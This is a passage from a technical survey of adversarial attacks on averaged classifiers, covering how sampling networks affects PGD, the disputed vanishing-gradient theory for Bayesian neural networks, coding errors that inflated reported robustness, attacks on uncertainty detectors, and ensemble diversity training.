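With p = 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3 across networks, sampling M = 10 networks gives a bias of about 0.013, while the random error in the loss has a standard deviation of about 0.16. The bias shrinks as 1/M and the random error only as 1/√M, so the random error is usually the bigger problem. With M = 1, however, the expected value of the sampled loss equals the average of the networks' losses, which is the wrong objective for attacking the averaged prediction.

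A signed step avoids this bias because the logarithm only reverses and rescales the gradient of the sampled mean. That gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the full average. The bias matters only to attacks that also use the size of the gradient, such as those with momentum.

Taking the sign causes a different problem when the gradients are skewed across networks. Suppose 70% of the networks have a loss gradient of −1 for some input value and 30% have a gradient of +3. The mean is +0.2, so the attacker should raise the value, but an attacker who samples one network per step will lower it 70% of the time. Taking more steps does not help. With ten networks per step, the average has the right sign 62% of the time.

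### Fresh networks or a fixed set

The attacker can draw M new networks at every PGD step or draw M networks once and reuse them. Drawing new networks each time uses MT networks over T steps, and the gradient changes randomly between steps, so the search may never converge. Reusing the same networks removes this randomness, but the perturbation can overfit to peculiarities of those M networks that the rest of the posterior does not share.

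This overfitting makes the loss on a fixed set too optimistic for the attacker. Write L̂ for the loss on the sampled set and L for the loss of the full average. Then

E[max L̂(δ)] ≥ max E[L̂(δ)] ≥ max L(δ).

The first inequality holds because the attacker can choose a different δ for each sample, and the second follows from Jensen's inequality. When PGD attacks a known set of members, the loss it finds is a lower bound on the maximum loss. The loss on a posterior sample is not guaranteed to be a lower bound, so evaluators need to score the perturbation on networks that the attack did not use.

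Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, cite a standard optimisation result that the error after T steps is of order 1/T + s/√T, where s measures the noise in each gradient. Averaging M networks at each step divides s by √M, so the second term becomes proportional to 1/√(MT) and depends only on the total number of networks sampled. The attacker might as well use one new network per step and take more steps. But this result assumes plain gradient steps, a suitable step size and a loss with a single peak, and signed steps on a neural network don't reliably satisfy any of these assumptions.

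Däubener and Fischer found that PGD with 100 steps became stronger when it sampled more networks per step, even though sampling one per step already used 100 different networks in total.

### One network per step against an average: Adv-BNN

Adv-BNN (2018) trains a Bayesian neural network on adversarial perturbations as a defence. The paper tests this defence with PGD, drawing one new network at each step, and reports that it is more robust than an ordinary network with adversarial training.

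In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) repeated the test on STL-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, using the designers' code and pretrained models. He compared the designers' attack with one that averages the gradients of several networks at each step. Both attacks ran for 150 steps, and the defence averaged 40 networks for each prediction. He also retuned the non-Bayesian network, which made it more robust than the designers' baseline.

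| Model | Unaltered images | Radius 0.035, one network per step | Radius 0.035, averaged gradients | Radius 0.07, one network per step | Radius 0.07, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Non-Bayesian network, ordinary PGD | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |

Under the original one-network attack, Adv-BNN leads by 7.0 points at the smaller radius and 10.3 at the larger one. When the attack averages gradients over several networks, Adv-BNN trails by 0.3 and 2.2 points. Adding steps beyond 150 did not make the attacks stronger, so too few steps cannot explain why the one-network attack was weaker.

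Both attacks target the average of the losses, so the difference between them comes from gradient noise. An attack on the loss of the averaged prediction might lower accuracy further. The comparison covers only one dataset because Zimmermann found problems in the published code for the others. He does not state in the comment how many gradients he averaged. Training Adv-BNN on averaged attacks recovered at most a few points.

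Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, made two changes to Zimmermann's attack. They started from a random point in the ball, partly because the expected gradient may be zero at the original image, and they stepped along the sign of the averaged gradient instead of the gradient itself. The signed version was consistently stronger in their tests on MNIST and FashionMNIST, which used 20 steps and a radius of 0.1. They also ran PGD on a single network with the posterior mean weights, and reported only the strongest of the three attacks.

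### A shortcut through the posterior mean

Däubener and colleagues asked whether attacking a single network could replace sampling. Their method, MEAN, sets each weight to its mean under the variational posterior and attacks the resulting network. If the weights vary little, this network's prediction is close to the averaged prediction.

The experiment used 1,000 images each from MNIST and FashionMNIST, and 50 networks sampled from the posterior classified the attacked images. FGSM on the mean network was about as strong as FGSM on five sampled networks for MNIST and seven for FashionMNIST. On MNIST, the mean-network attack took 88 milliseconds per batch, compared with 366 for the five-network attack.

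The shortcut did less well when compared with ten-step PGD that sampled fresh networks at each step. It beat PGD with one network per step and matched PGD with two on FashionMNIST, but it was weaker than the other sampled PGD attacks. Running PGD on the mean network was still weaker, because the perturbations overfitted to that network and worked less well on the posterior samples. MEAN is therefore useful for quick comparisons during development, but too weak to support a claim of robustness.

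The method also depends on the shape of the posterior. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and averaging their weights can then produce a network that computes a different function. A network with the mean weights of separately trained members, or of widely spread HMC samples, is therefore a poor approximation to their averaged prediction.

### Reducing the noise without more samples

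Momentum lets the attacker reuse gradients from earlier steps. If a running average keeps 90% of its previous value at each step and the true gradient barely changes between steps, the average is as precise as one over 19 times as many networks, so sampling ten new networks per step gives about the precision of 190. The attacker should take the sign after averaging, because averaging the signs would leave the error caused by skewed slopes.

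Sitawarin and colleagues tested momentum on a defence that applies random transformations to an image, runs each version through the same network and averages the predicted probabilities. Each random transformation in effect creates a different member. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the usual attack with averaged gradients left 70.8% accuracy at a radius of 16/255. Their attack, which combined several momentum terms, a margin loss on the averaged logits and a change to how gradients flow back through the network, left 6.3%. Accuracy was 51% without momentum and 23% with momentum but without the new loss.

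Across the losses Däubener and Fischer compared, attacks with less variable gradients were stronger. The margin loss also has the advantage that its sampled gradient is unbiased, although they note that this holds only while the strongest wrong class stays the same. The gains were much smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 33.8% to 29.9%.

The attacker can also reduce variance for a fixed set of members. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021) adapts a technique from network training. The attacker computes the full average gradient once, then takes several inner steps, each with one randomly chosen member. Each inner step uses the full average plus the change in that member's gradient since the average was computed. This change is small while the image has moved little, so choosing a single member adds little noise.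 The paper uses the method to fool networks outside the ensemble.

### Scoring on unseen networks

The PGD code given earlier stops as soon as the averaged prediction is wrong. This is safe when the members are fixed, but it can overstate the attack's success when the attacker redraws them. Suppose a classifier uses one random network per prediction and misclassifies an altered image only 5% of the time. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one error is 99.4%, so counting the first error as a success would make the attack appear to work almost every time.

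*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) avoids this by saving the altered images and scoring them separately. It studies defences that pass each image through a generative model with random noise before classifying it. An earlier attack, DiffAttack, had reportedly cut one such defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues reran it and scored its images with 50 new random draws each, accuracy was 61.57%. Their own attack, which averages 20 draws per step and uses exact gradients, reduced accuracy to 42.75% under the same scoring.

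Stopping early can also make an attack too weak. Sitawarin and colleagues' Imagenette defence kept 85.5% accuracy against the AutoAttack suite, far more than against the simpler averaged attack. They attribute this partly to AutoAttack stopping at the first error instead of continuing to raise the expected loss.

Reporting the lowest accuracy seen during a run has a similar flaw. In a small test of a diffusion-based defence, *Keep It Real* (2025) found an average accuracy of 28.1% between steps 50 and 100, but a minimum of 21.9%. Using the same networks to choose the best of several restarts and to compute the final score would introduce the same bias. The attacker can prevent this by using separate samples of networks to compute the perturbations, choose among them and measure the final accuracy.

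The number of networks used for scoring mainly affects the precision of the result. Du and colleagues repeated an attack three times on the same 60 images. With one draw per prediction, accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 58.3%; with 50 draws, it ranged from 55.0% to 58.3%. When Däubener and Fischer increased the number of networks averaged for each prediction from 1 to 100, using a Bayesian network trained on FashionMNIST, accuracy under attack rose only from 35.8% to 36.5%. Using few networks widens the angle between the perturbation and the shortest path to the decision boundary, but also lengthens the gradient, and in their analysis the two effects cancel.

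### Choosing a number

Recent evaluations of randomised defences mostly average over 5 to 20 draws per step. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses 5 draws with 5 restarts. *TARO* (2026) uses 20 draws for both the attack and the defence, and *ADBM* (2024) uses 20 draws at each of 200 steps, or 4,000 draws per image. For Bayesian networks, the number of samples ranges from 10 (Feng and colleagues) to 250 (Carbone and colleagues).

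A number of draws that is enough for one model or radius may be too small for another. *DRIFT* (2025) attacked a randomised defence with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Going from 10 to 20 draws lowered robust accuracy by 1.06 points at 1/255 and by 6.34 points at 8/255. Going from 5 to 20 lowered it by about 6 points at 1/255 and about 19 at radii from 4/255 to 8/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found a large gain from 1 to 5 draws and little from 5 to 10, but it measured how well perturbations transferred to other defences.

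If the defender predicts from a single random draw, the attacker cannot remove all the uncertainty by sampling more draws. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, cite two earlier estimates of a diffusion-based defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10. It was 46.84% under an attack with averaged gradients, but 16.8% when the evaluation controlled the randomness. They describe the difference as gradient masking that averaging cannot remove. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker should be allowed to know the defender's random draws. The question matters less when the defender averages over many networks, because the averaged prediction hardly changes from one sample to the next.

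An attacker can test a candidate M without knowing the true gradient by drawing two independent sets of M networks, computing both gradients at the same image and counting how many signs agree. If each sign is wrong with probability q, the two sets agree on a fraction (1 − q)² + q² of the input values. Agreement of 75% means that about 15% of the signs in each set are wrong, or more if the error rate varies between input values. Agreement near 50% means that the signs are almost pure noise. The attacker can then keep doubling M until the accuracy of unseen networks stops falling, preferably measured at the largest radius of interest.

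Memory need not limit the number of networks, M, because the attacker can process them one at a time. Vadera, Shukla and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods*, point out that an attacker with the training data need not even store them all, because rerunning the sampler from a saved starting point and random seed regenerates each one. They present their formula as the gradient for the averaged prediction, but it averages the gradients of the networks' losses. The weighted average given earlier for FGSM does target the averaged prediction and needs no more memory, but computing time still grows in proportion to M.

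## Does averaging over a Bayesian posterior protect against these attacks?

Carbone and colleagues argued in 2020 that averaging over a Bayesian posterior can protect against these attacks. They reasoned that, in an idealised limit, the loss gradients of the networks in the posterior cancel out, leaving FGSM and PGD no gradient to follow. Their experiments seemed to support this, with accuracies of up to 97% under attack. Feng and colleagues later found errors in the code for those experiments. In Feng and colleagues' own tests, Bayesian networks were about as easy to fool as ordinary ones.

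### The vanishing-gradient theorem

The theorem depends on the shape of the data. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, but most combinations of values look like random noise. The images that look like digits lie on a thin surface in the 784-dimensional space. This surface is called the data manifold, and it is the set of all inputs that the data source can produce. Moving from a digit in some directions follows the manifold to other digit images, perhaps with a thicker stroke or more slant, while moving in other directions leads off it to images that no training set contains.

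The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The network has so many weights that it can represent any function the argument needs.
- Training data are unlimited and training has converged, so every network in the posterior has zero loss everywhere on the manifold.
- The prediction averages over the true posterior and not an approximation to it.
- The prior is uninformative, which means that it favours no setting of the weights over another.
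- The manifold is smooth almost everywhere.

Write p_w for the prediction of a network with weights w. The theorem states that, at almost every point x on the manifold,

E_w[∇L(p_w(x), y)] = 0.

The first step of the proof shows that any nonzero gradient of the loss at x must be perpendicular to the manifold. Every network has zero loss at x and at all nearby points on the manifold, so moving along the manifold does not change the loss. If the manifold filled the whole space around x, no perpendicular direction would exist, and a gradient attack would fail even against a single network. Vulnerability therefore requires a manifold with fewer dimensions than the input space, but this condition does not guarantee vulnerability.

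The next step of the proof concerns directions off the manifold, where the training data do not constrain the networks. Suppose a network has gradient v at x in these directions. Adding a function that is zero on the manifold and has gradient −2v at x changes the network's gradient to −v without changing any prediction on the manifold. A large enough network can represent the new function with different weights. Both networks fit the data equally well, so they get the same posterior weight and their gradients cancel.

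On this account, averaging protects because the networks disagree about inputs off the data manifold. Carbone and colleagues therefore expected the bootstrap to give no protection. It trains each network on a random resample of the data, which makes the networks differ along the manifold instead.

### Gaps in the proof

A conference reviewer of Carbone and colleagues' paper objected that the proof never shows the mean gradient to be zero. The researchers replied that two networks with the same fit and the same prior density also have the same posterior density. Their reply compares pairs of weight settings but does not account for how many settings produce each gradient. If 99% of the posterior probability belonged to networks with a slope of +1 and 1% to networks with a slope of −1, every network could have a partner with the opposite slope, yet the mean slope would be 0.98.

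Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, call the earlier result a conjecture and prove a version of it. They use the fact that a BNN with infinitely wide layers and independent Gaussian priors behaves like a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. After training on inputs x_1, x_2 and so on, the mean prediction of a Gaussian process has the form

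m(x) = Σ_i a_i K(x, x_i),

where the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are and the numbers a_i depend on the training data. Suppose that K depends only on the inner product of its inputs, so that K(x, x_i) = g(x·x_i), and that all the data lie in a linear subspace, such as a plane through the origin. Let v be a direction at right angles to this subspace. The slope of the mean in that direction is

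Σ_i a_i g′(x·x_i)(v·x_i) = 0,

because v·x_i is zero for every training input. Similar arguments cover the kernels of wide neural networks, and both regression and classification.

This proof requires infinite width and a manifold that is a linear subspace, but not unlimited data. Handwritten digits do not form a linear subspace, since the average of a 3 and a 7 is usually a blur of both. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved manifolds when nearby training inputs dominate the prediction, but do not prove it.

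Their theorem is also about the gradient of the network's output, whereas the original was about the gradient of the loss. The difference matters because cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, and a smooth function is flat at its lowest point. A single network with exactly zero loss at x therefore has no loss gradient there, even without averaging. Another reviewer made the related argument that, with enough data, the posterior concentrates on weights that fit the data, and any sensible loss is flat at a perfect prediction. The researchers answered that this assumes a model of fixed size that can represent the true function. Even so, the argument suggests that a vanishing loss gradient may reflect a near-perfect fit rather than Bayesian averaging. Ordinary networks can also fit their training images almost perfectly, yet they are easy to fool.

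### Why a zero gradient does not imply robustness

The theorem describes the slope at the unaltered image, but an attack can use any image within ε of it. Suppose two networks each sort a single number into one of two classes, and ε = 0.3. When the input changes by δ, their logits for the true class are 2 + 5δ − 50δ² and 2 − 5δ − 50δ².

| δ | Network 1 | Network 2 | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
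| 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 0.1 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.806 |
| 0.2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.500 |
| 0.3 | 0.269 | 0.018 | 0.143 |

At δ = 0 the slopes of the two logits are +5 and −5, which cancel. FGSM therefore leaves the input unchanged, and so would PGD if it started at the original input. But any change larger than 0.2, in either direction, makes the averaged prediction wrong. PGD finds such a change easily from a random starting point, because the gradient is non-zero everywhere in the allowed range except at δ = 0.

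The proved result has the same limitation. Bortolussi and colleagues plot the mean slope perpendicular to the manifold for a Gaussian process trained on a line in two dimensions. This slope is zero on the line but not away from it, so an attacker who starts at a random point in the ball can find a gradient to follow.

The cancellation also holds only on average. The variance of the gradient across networks stays above zero, so an attacker who samples M networks will see a small leftover gradient from sampling noise. Even a tiny mean gradient can guide FGSM because it uses only the gradient's signs, and Carbone and colleagues give this as a reason to test the attacks directly.

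### The first experiments

Carbone and colleagues first measured the average loss gradient on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and FashionMNIST. Its entries shrank as the researchers sampled more networks, and settled around zero by about 100 samples. The gradients of single networks were much larger. But averaging shrinks the noise in any set of gradients that disagree, so these measurements show that the mean is small compared with the individual gradients, not that it is zero.

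They then attacked 500 images with ε = 0.1, using 250 posterior samples to compute each gradient. PGD ran for 15 steps from one starting point. For comparison, a random attack added +0.1 or −0.1 to each pixel. The table gives the accuracy after each attack.

| Images and inference method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
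| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

Random signs did more damage than either gradient attack in three of the four rows. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that vanishing gradients make FGSM and PGD ineffective. It also suggests that PGD's search failed, because the random images lie in the same l-infinity ball. The FashionMNIST network trained by variational inference has a robust accuracy of at most 74.4%, regardless of the accuracy measured under PGD. PGD was also weaker than FGSM in three rows, although it should normally be stronger.

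The table has no ordinary network for comparison, and a reviewer asked for one, along with an ensemble. The researchers responded with results on 1,000 MNIST images, without stating the radius:

| Model | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 97.69% | 21.19% | 1.45% |
| Ensemble of 100 networks | 99.4% | 20.6% | 0.3% |
| BNN, variational inference | 96.1% | 90.0% | 89.8% |

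They concluded that averaging networks with different starting weights is not enough for robustness. Their attacks could also break the averaged prediction of 100 networks, so something specific to the BNN was stopping them. Cancelling gradients would explain this, but so would a numerical problem that affected only the BNN. PGD improved on FGSM by about 20 points against the single network and the ensemble, but by only 0.2 points against the BNN, which again suggests that the search was stuck.

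Carbone and colleagues also trained more than 1,000 BNNs with different settings. Among those sampled with HMC, the more accurate networks changed their predictions less under FGSM, whereas ordinary networks showed the opposite trend. BNNs trained by variational inference behaved more like ordinary networks. The theorem predicts the HMC trend, because more accurate networks are closer to zero loss. But they may also be more confident, and very confident predictions can make FGSM fail for purely numerical reasons.

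### Carlini–Wagner and gradient-free attacks

Bortolussi and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of 512 units, using 50 posterior samples for each attack. They set ε to 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for FashionMNIST. They also tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients too but optimises a different objective.

| Images and training method | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
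|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| FashionMNIST, ordinary | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| FashionMNIST, variational inference | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

The BNNs still did better than the ordinary networks, but by less than before. On MNIST, the variational inference network was 50.8% accurate under PGD, compared with 93.8% in the 2020 experiment at the same radius. The networks and the number of samples differed, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The HMC network kept most of its accuracy under attack, but its accuracy without an attack was only 91.4%.

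An attack that does not need gradients might still succeed if the gradients were useless, so Bortolussi and colleagues tried ZOO. It estimates the slope by changing an input value slightly and measuring the change in the model's output. They chose it because it had worked against networks that hide their gradients. ZOO was much less effective on BNNs than on ordinary networks, and least effective on BNNs sampled with HMC.

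This result does not rule out gradient masking. ZOO avoids errors in the gradient code, but it estimates the same gradient. If a network is so confident that the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1 at both query points, the estimated gradient is also zero. A model can defeat both PGD and ZOO in this way and still have adversarial examples nearby.

The clearest support for the theory comes from a small regression problem that meets the linear manifold assumption, with inputs on a line in two dimensions. All the networks have one hidden layer. With 512 hidden units, the average slope perpendicular to the line was between 0.013 and 0.048 for HMC, depending on the assumed noise in the data, and 0.123 for an ordinary network. The slope along the line was roughly 1.2 to 1.5 for both. Widening the ordinary network from 16 to 512 units also reduced its slope perpendicular to the line, from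 0.434 to 0.123, so some of the benefit comes from width alone.

In their 2025 journal article, Bortolussi and colleagues still present Bayesian neural networks as more robust than ordinary networks to both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks.

### Errors in the attack code

Däubener and colleagues noted in 2020 that other researchers had already broken Bayesian networks by approximating the gradient with several posterior samples, despite the theoretical arguments. Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind the robustness claims, including the code from the 2020 paper, and found three problems.

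The code averaged the gradients of the networks' losses, which, as shown earlier, optimises the wrong objective for an averaged prediction.

The code also applied the softmax twice, the mistake described earlier for FGSM. If p denotes the probabilities that the model passes to the loss function, the function computes

−p_y + log Σ_k exp(p_k).

With ten classes, the faulty loss ranges from −1 + log(e + 9) = 1.46, when the true class has probability 1, to log(e + 9) = 2.46, when a wrong class has probability 1. The proper cross-entropy loss ranges from zero to infinity. The narrow range alone would not harm a signed step, which ignores the size of the gradient. But the faulty loss also depends on how the wrong classes share the remaining probability, so it can change the direction of the step.

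The third problem was that the Bayesian networks produced very large logits, which led to overflow and left many gradients at exactly zero. For example, suppose the true class's logit is 104 higher than every other class's. The softmax probabilities of the wrong classes are then about e^(−104), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The true class gets a probability of exactly 1 and the gradient of the loss is exactly zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged and the evaluation counts it as robust. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic only raises the necessary gap to about 745.

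Smaller leads can also make the computed gradient inaccurate. Yu and colleagues show that the possible relative error in the gradient of a correctly classified image grows as 1 − p_y shrinks. With two classes and a lead of 20 logits, 1 − p_y is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, well below the relative precision of 32-bit numbers, about 10⁻⁷. Their rescaling, mentioned earlier, divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, up to a constant.

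Brendel and Bethge (2017) had already described this kind of failure in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, which examined a defence that pushes a network's hidden units into the flat parts of their response curves. A sigmoid network trained this way kept 96.6% accuracy under FGSM, but for 97.9% of the images every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, so FGSM left those images unchanged. They then computed the gradient on a copy of the network with gentler response curves and applied the resulting perturbations to the original, whose accuracy fell to 1.7%. In a ReLU version the softmax had saturated instead, and scaling down the last layer reduced accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

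Feng and colleagues used a similar remedy. They divided the BNN's logits by 100 while computing the perturbation, then tested the perturbed image on the original networks. The errors are real because the unmodified classifier makes them.

### What the corrected attacks found

| Inference method on MNIST | Attack | Reported in 2020, ε = 0.1 | Corrected, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
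| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational inference | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

Feng and colleagues present these figures side by side, but the original experiment used ε = 0.1, while their appendix gives ε = 0.3 for the corrected attack. The corrected PGD attack also took 40 steps instead of 15. Some of the drop therefore comes from the stronger attack rather than the code fix. The comparison shows that these networks are not robust at ε = 0.3, the standard MNIST radius, but it does not give their accuracy at ε = 0.1.

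Two other cases keep the radius fixed. *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2021) proposed a regularisation method. Its code attacked one randomly drawn network instead of the average and used a PGD step size of 10,000 or more. Each signed step that large moves every pixel to the edge of its allowed range, so PGD can only jump between corners of the cube. At ε = 0.3, fixing the code lowered accuracy from 25.30% to 8.63% under FGSM and from 3.64% to 0.04% under PGD.

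The other case is a method for training BNNs with certified robustness, published by Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues in 2021. Its code also had the double softmax and averaged the gradients. Feng and colleagues report that an HMC network's robust accuracy on FashionMNIST at ε = 0.1 was 40% with these errors and about 6% once they were fixed. Coding errors alone can therefore make a BNN look much more robust than it is.

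The researchers changed several things at once, so their results do not show how much each error contributed. They call the theoretical argument correct in the infinite limit, but say that it does not seem to explain the experiments. The corrected attacks support this view, because fixing the code could not have given PGD a useful direction if the gradients had cancelled. The posteriors in these experiments must have been far from that limit.

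### Bayesian and ordinary networks under the same attack

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with HMC, dropout, standard variational inference and function-space variational inference. This last method fits the distribution of the functions the network computes instead of the distribution of its weights. The attacks used the standard radii and ten posterior samples per step, with 40 steps for PGD. The final prediction used 100 posterior samples.

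These are the results for a four-layer convolutional network:

| Method | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, unaltered | FashionMNIST, FGSM | FashionMNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26% | 21.44% | 0.57% | 92.33% | 32.79% | 6.73% |
| Dropout | 99.39% | 10.19% | 0.52% | 93.04% | 18.45% | 5.37% |
| Variational inference | 99.21% | 2.60% | 0.64% | 92.58% | 13.95% | 5.50% |
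| Function-space variational inference | 99.27% | 41.94% | 0.60% | 92.58% | 23.93% | 5.45% |
| Ordinary network | 99.34% | 37.18% | 1.10% | 92.27% | 34.73% | 8.02% |

Under PGD, the ordinary network kept slightly more accuracy than any of the Bayesian ones on both datasets. FGSM gives a misleading ranking on MNIST, where function-space variational inference scores far higher than standard variational inference even though PGD breaks both.

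On CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues used an 18-layer residual network and did not run HMC. PGD reduced the accuracy of the other three methods to between 4.23% and 5.25%. The researchers did not try to push these figures to zero, but they believe a better-tuned attack could.

The researchers also repeated the attacks over a range of smaller radii while varying the prior, learning rate and length of training. Robust accuracy at small radii depended heavily on these settings and on the random seed, but the BNNs showed no marked advantage over ordinary networks. This is the best evidence on whether Bayesian averaging helps at the radius Carbone and colleagues used, and it does not support their claim.

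The HMC results leave the most room for doubt, because HMC comes closest to the true posterior that the theorem requires. The HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters. Feng and colleagues trained it on 10,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images, discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100. In their appendix, they report about 96% accuracy for this setup, but the table above gives 99.26%, so the table may come from a different run. A run this short may also cover only part of the posterior. They accept that the robustness of larger networks sampled with HMC is still an open question.

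A BNN can also train on attacked images, as Adv-BNN does. Feng and colleagues point out that replacing the training data with altered images changes the likelihood, so the result no longer approximates the posterior for the original data. Any robustness the network gains may come from adversarial training rather than Bayesian averaging.

### Attacking the uncertainty

Even if a BNN misclassifies an altered image, its uncertainty might reveal the attack. The usual measure is the entropy of the averaged prediction,

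H(p̄) = −Σ_k p̄_k log p̄_k,

which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. Part of this total is the mean entropy of the members' own predictions. The rest, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from disagreement among the members. If two members both assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to two classes, the total is 0.69 and none of it is epistemic. If one member is certain of the first class and the other is certain of the second, the total is again 0.69, but all of it is epistemic.

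A detector can refuse to classify any image whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, reported that epistemic uncertainty helped a dropout network identify attacked pictures of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found three errors in the study's code. It applied the softmax twice, and it left the normalisation layers in training mode, so the statistics of each batch revealed whether its images were clean, noisy or attacked. It also clipped the noisy comparison images to the range 0 to 1 although their pixel values ran from 0 to 255, which destroyed most of their content. After the corrections, detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

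PGD still suffered from shrinking gradients on this network. The researchers avoided this by first attacking the network with dropout off, then turning dropout back on and taking 40 steps to lower the uncertainty. This attack cut accuracy to 2% and also fooled the detector.

For their own networks they designed a two-stage attack called PGD+:

1. Take 40 steps that raise the loss of the averaged prediction, using the BNN's own predicted class as the label.
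2. From that point, take 40 more steps that lower the entropy of the averaged prediction, while staying in the l-infinity ball around the original image.

The order matters because lowering the entropy at the original image would usually raise confidence in the correct answer, while lowering it once the prediction is wrong tends to raise confidence in the wrong answer. In the researchers' tests, PGD+ was stronger than either spending all 80 steps on accuracy or attacking a weighted sum of the two objectives.

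To score the detectors, they mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones and measured accuracy on the rest. They averaged this accuracy over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Random rejection gives about 50% if the model classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly. Under the same assumption, a perfect detector scores about 85%, and one that always rejects clean images first scores about 15%. (Feng and colleagues give 87.5% and 12.5%, which treat accuracy as a straight line between its end points.)

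| Method, MNIST | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.67% | 63.16% | 60.16% |
| Dropout | 83.33% | 24.58% | 27.33% |
| Variational inference | 74.98% | 35.28% | 20.28% |
| Function-space variational inference | 88.53% | 38.79% | 17.52% |

Two of the FGSM scores exceed 85% because FGSM leaves some attacked images correctly classified. FGSM also leaves attacked images more uncertain than clean ones, which helps explain why Rawat and colleagues, who tested only FGSM, thought uncertainty might expose attacks. PGD removes that signal for most methods even though it targets only accuracy, probably because it keeps raising the loss after the prediction has changed and so often ends at a confident mistake.

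Feng and colleagues describe all the detectors as failing, but HMC on MNIST stayed above 50% even under PGD+, so its uncertainty still carried some information about the attack. HMC scored only 41.30% on FashionMNIST, where the other methods scored between 24% and 29%. All three methods tested on CIFAR-10 scored about 20%.

The same approach defeats detectors of unfamiliar images. A network trained on digits should be uncertain about a picture of a shoe. Without an attack, the detectors scored about 84% on a mixture of MNIST and FashionMNIST images. Feng and colleagues then used PGD to lower the network's uncertainty about the clothing and left the digits unchanged. The detectors rejected the digits first, and scores fell to between 15% and 20% for the three approximate methods and to 47.16% for HMC, which is slightly worse than rejecting images at random.

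## Can an ensemble be trained so that its average resists attack?

Averaging the predictions of several networks gives almost no protection if the networks weren't trained to differ. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained networks separately on CIFAR-10 and attacked their averaged prediction with PGD at a radius of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. Accuracy fell to 1.1% with three networks and 2.8% with eight. Networks trained on the same images tend to rely on the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that fools one often fools the others.

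Diversity training optimizes the members together and adds a term to the loss that rewards differences between them. If the members' gradients point in different directions, an input change that misleads one member should have little effect on the others, and the averaged prediction should stay correct.

### How much disagreement can help

Two gradients can point in exactly opposite directions, but three or more cannot all do so. Among M gradients, the average cosine between pairs cannot fall below −1/(M − 1), which is −0.5 for three members and about −0.14 for eight. The designer of a large ensemble can therefore at best make the gradients roughly perpendicular.

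Orthogonal gradients among the members are not enough to stop an attacker. Suppose one member's output depends only on the left half of an image and another's only on the right half. Their gradients are orthogonal, but an attacker can still perturb both halves at full strength, because the l-infinity ball limits the change to each pixel separately.

Disagreement hinders the attacker more when the members react to the same pixels in opposite ways. Suppose all gradient entries have the same size, and each member's signs are random and independent of the others'. The attacker then does best by following the majority sign at each pixel. Under the linear approximation, this raises each member's loss by about 50% of the largest possible increase for that member when there are three members, 38% when there are five and 27% when there are eight. With eight members, the attacker would need about 3.7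 times the radius to raise each member's loss as much as by attacking it alone. Such disagreement would help an ensemble withstand somewhat larger perturbations, but would not make it immune.

### ADP: different wrong answers

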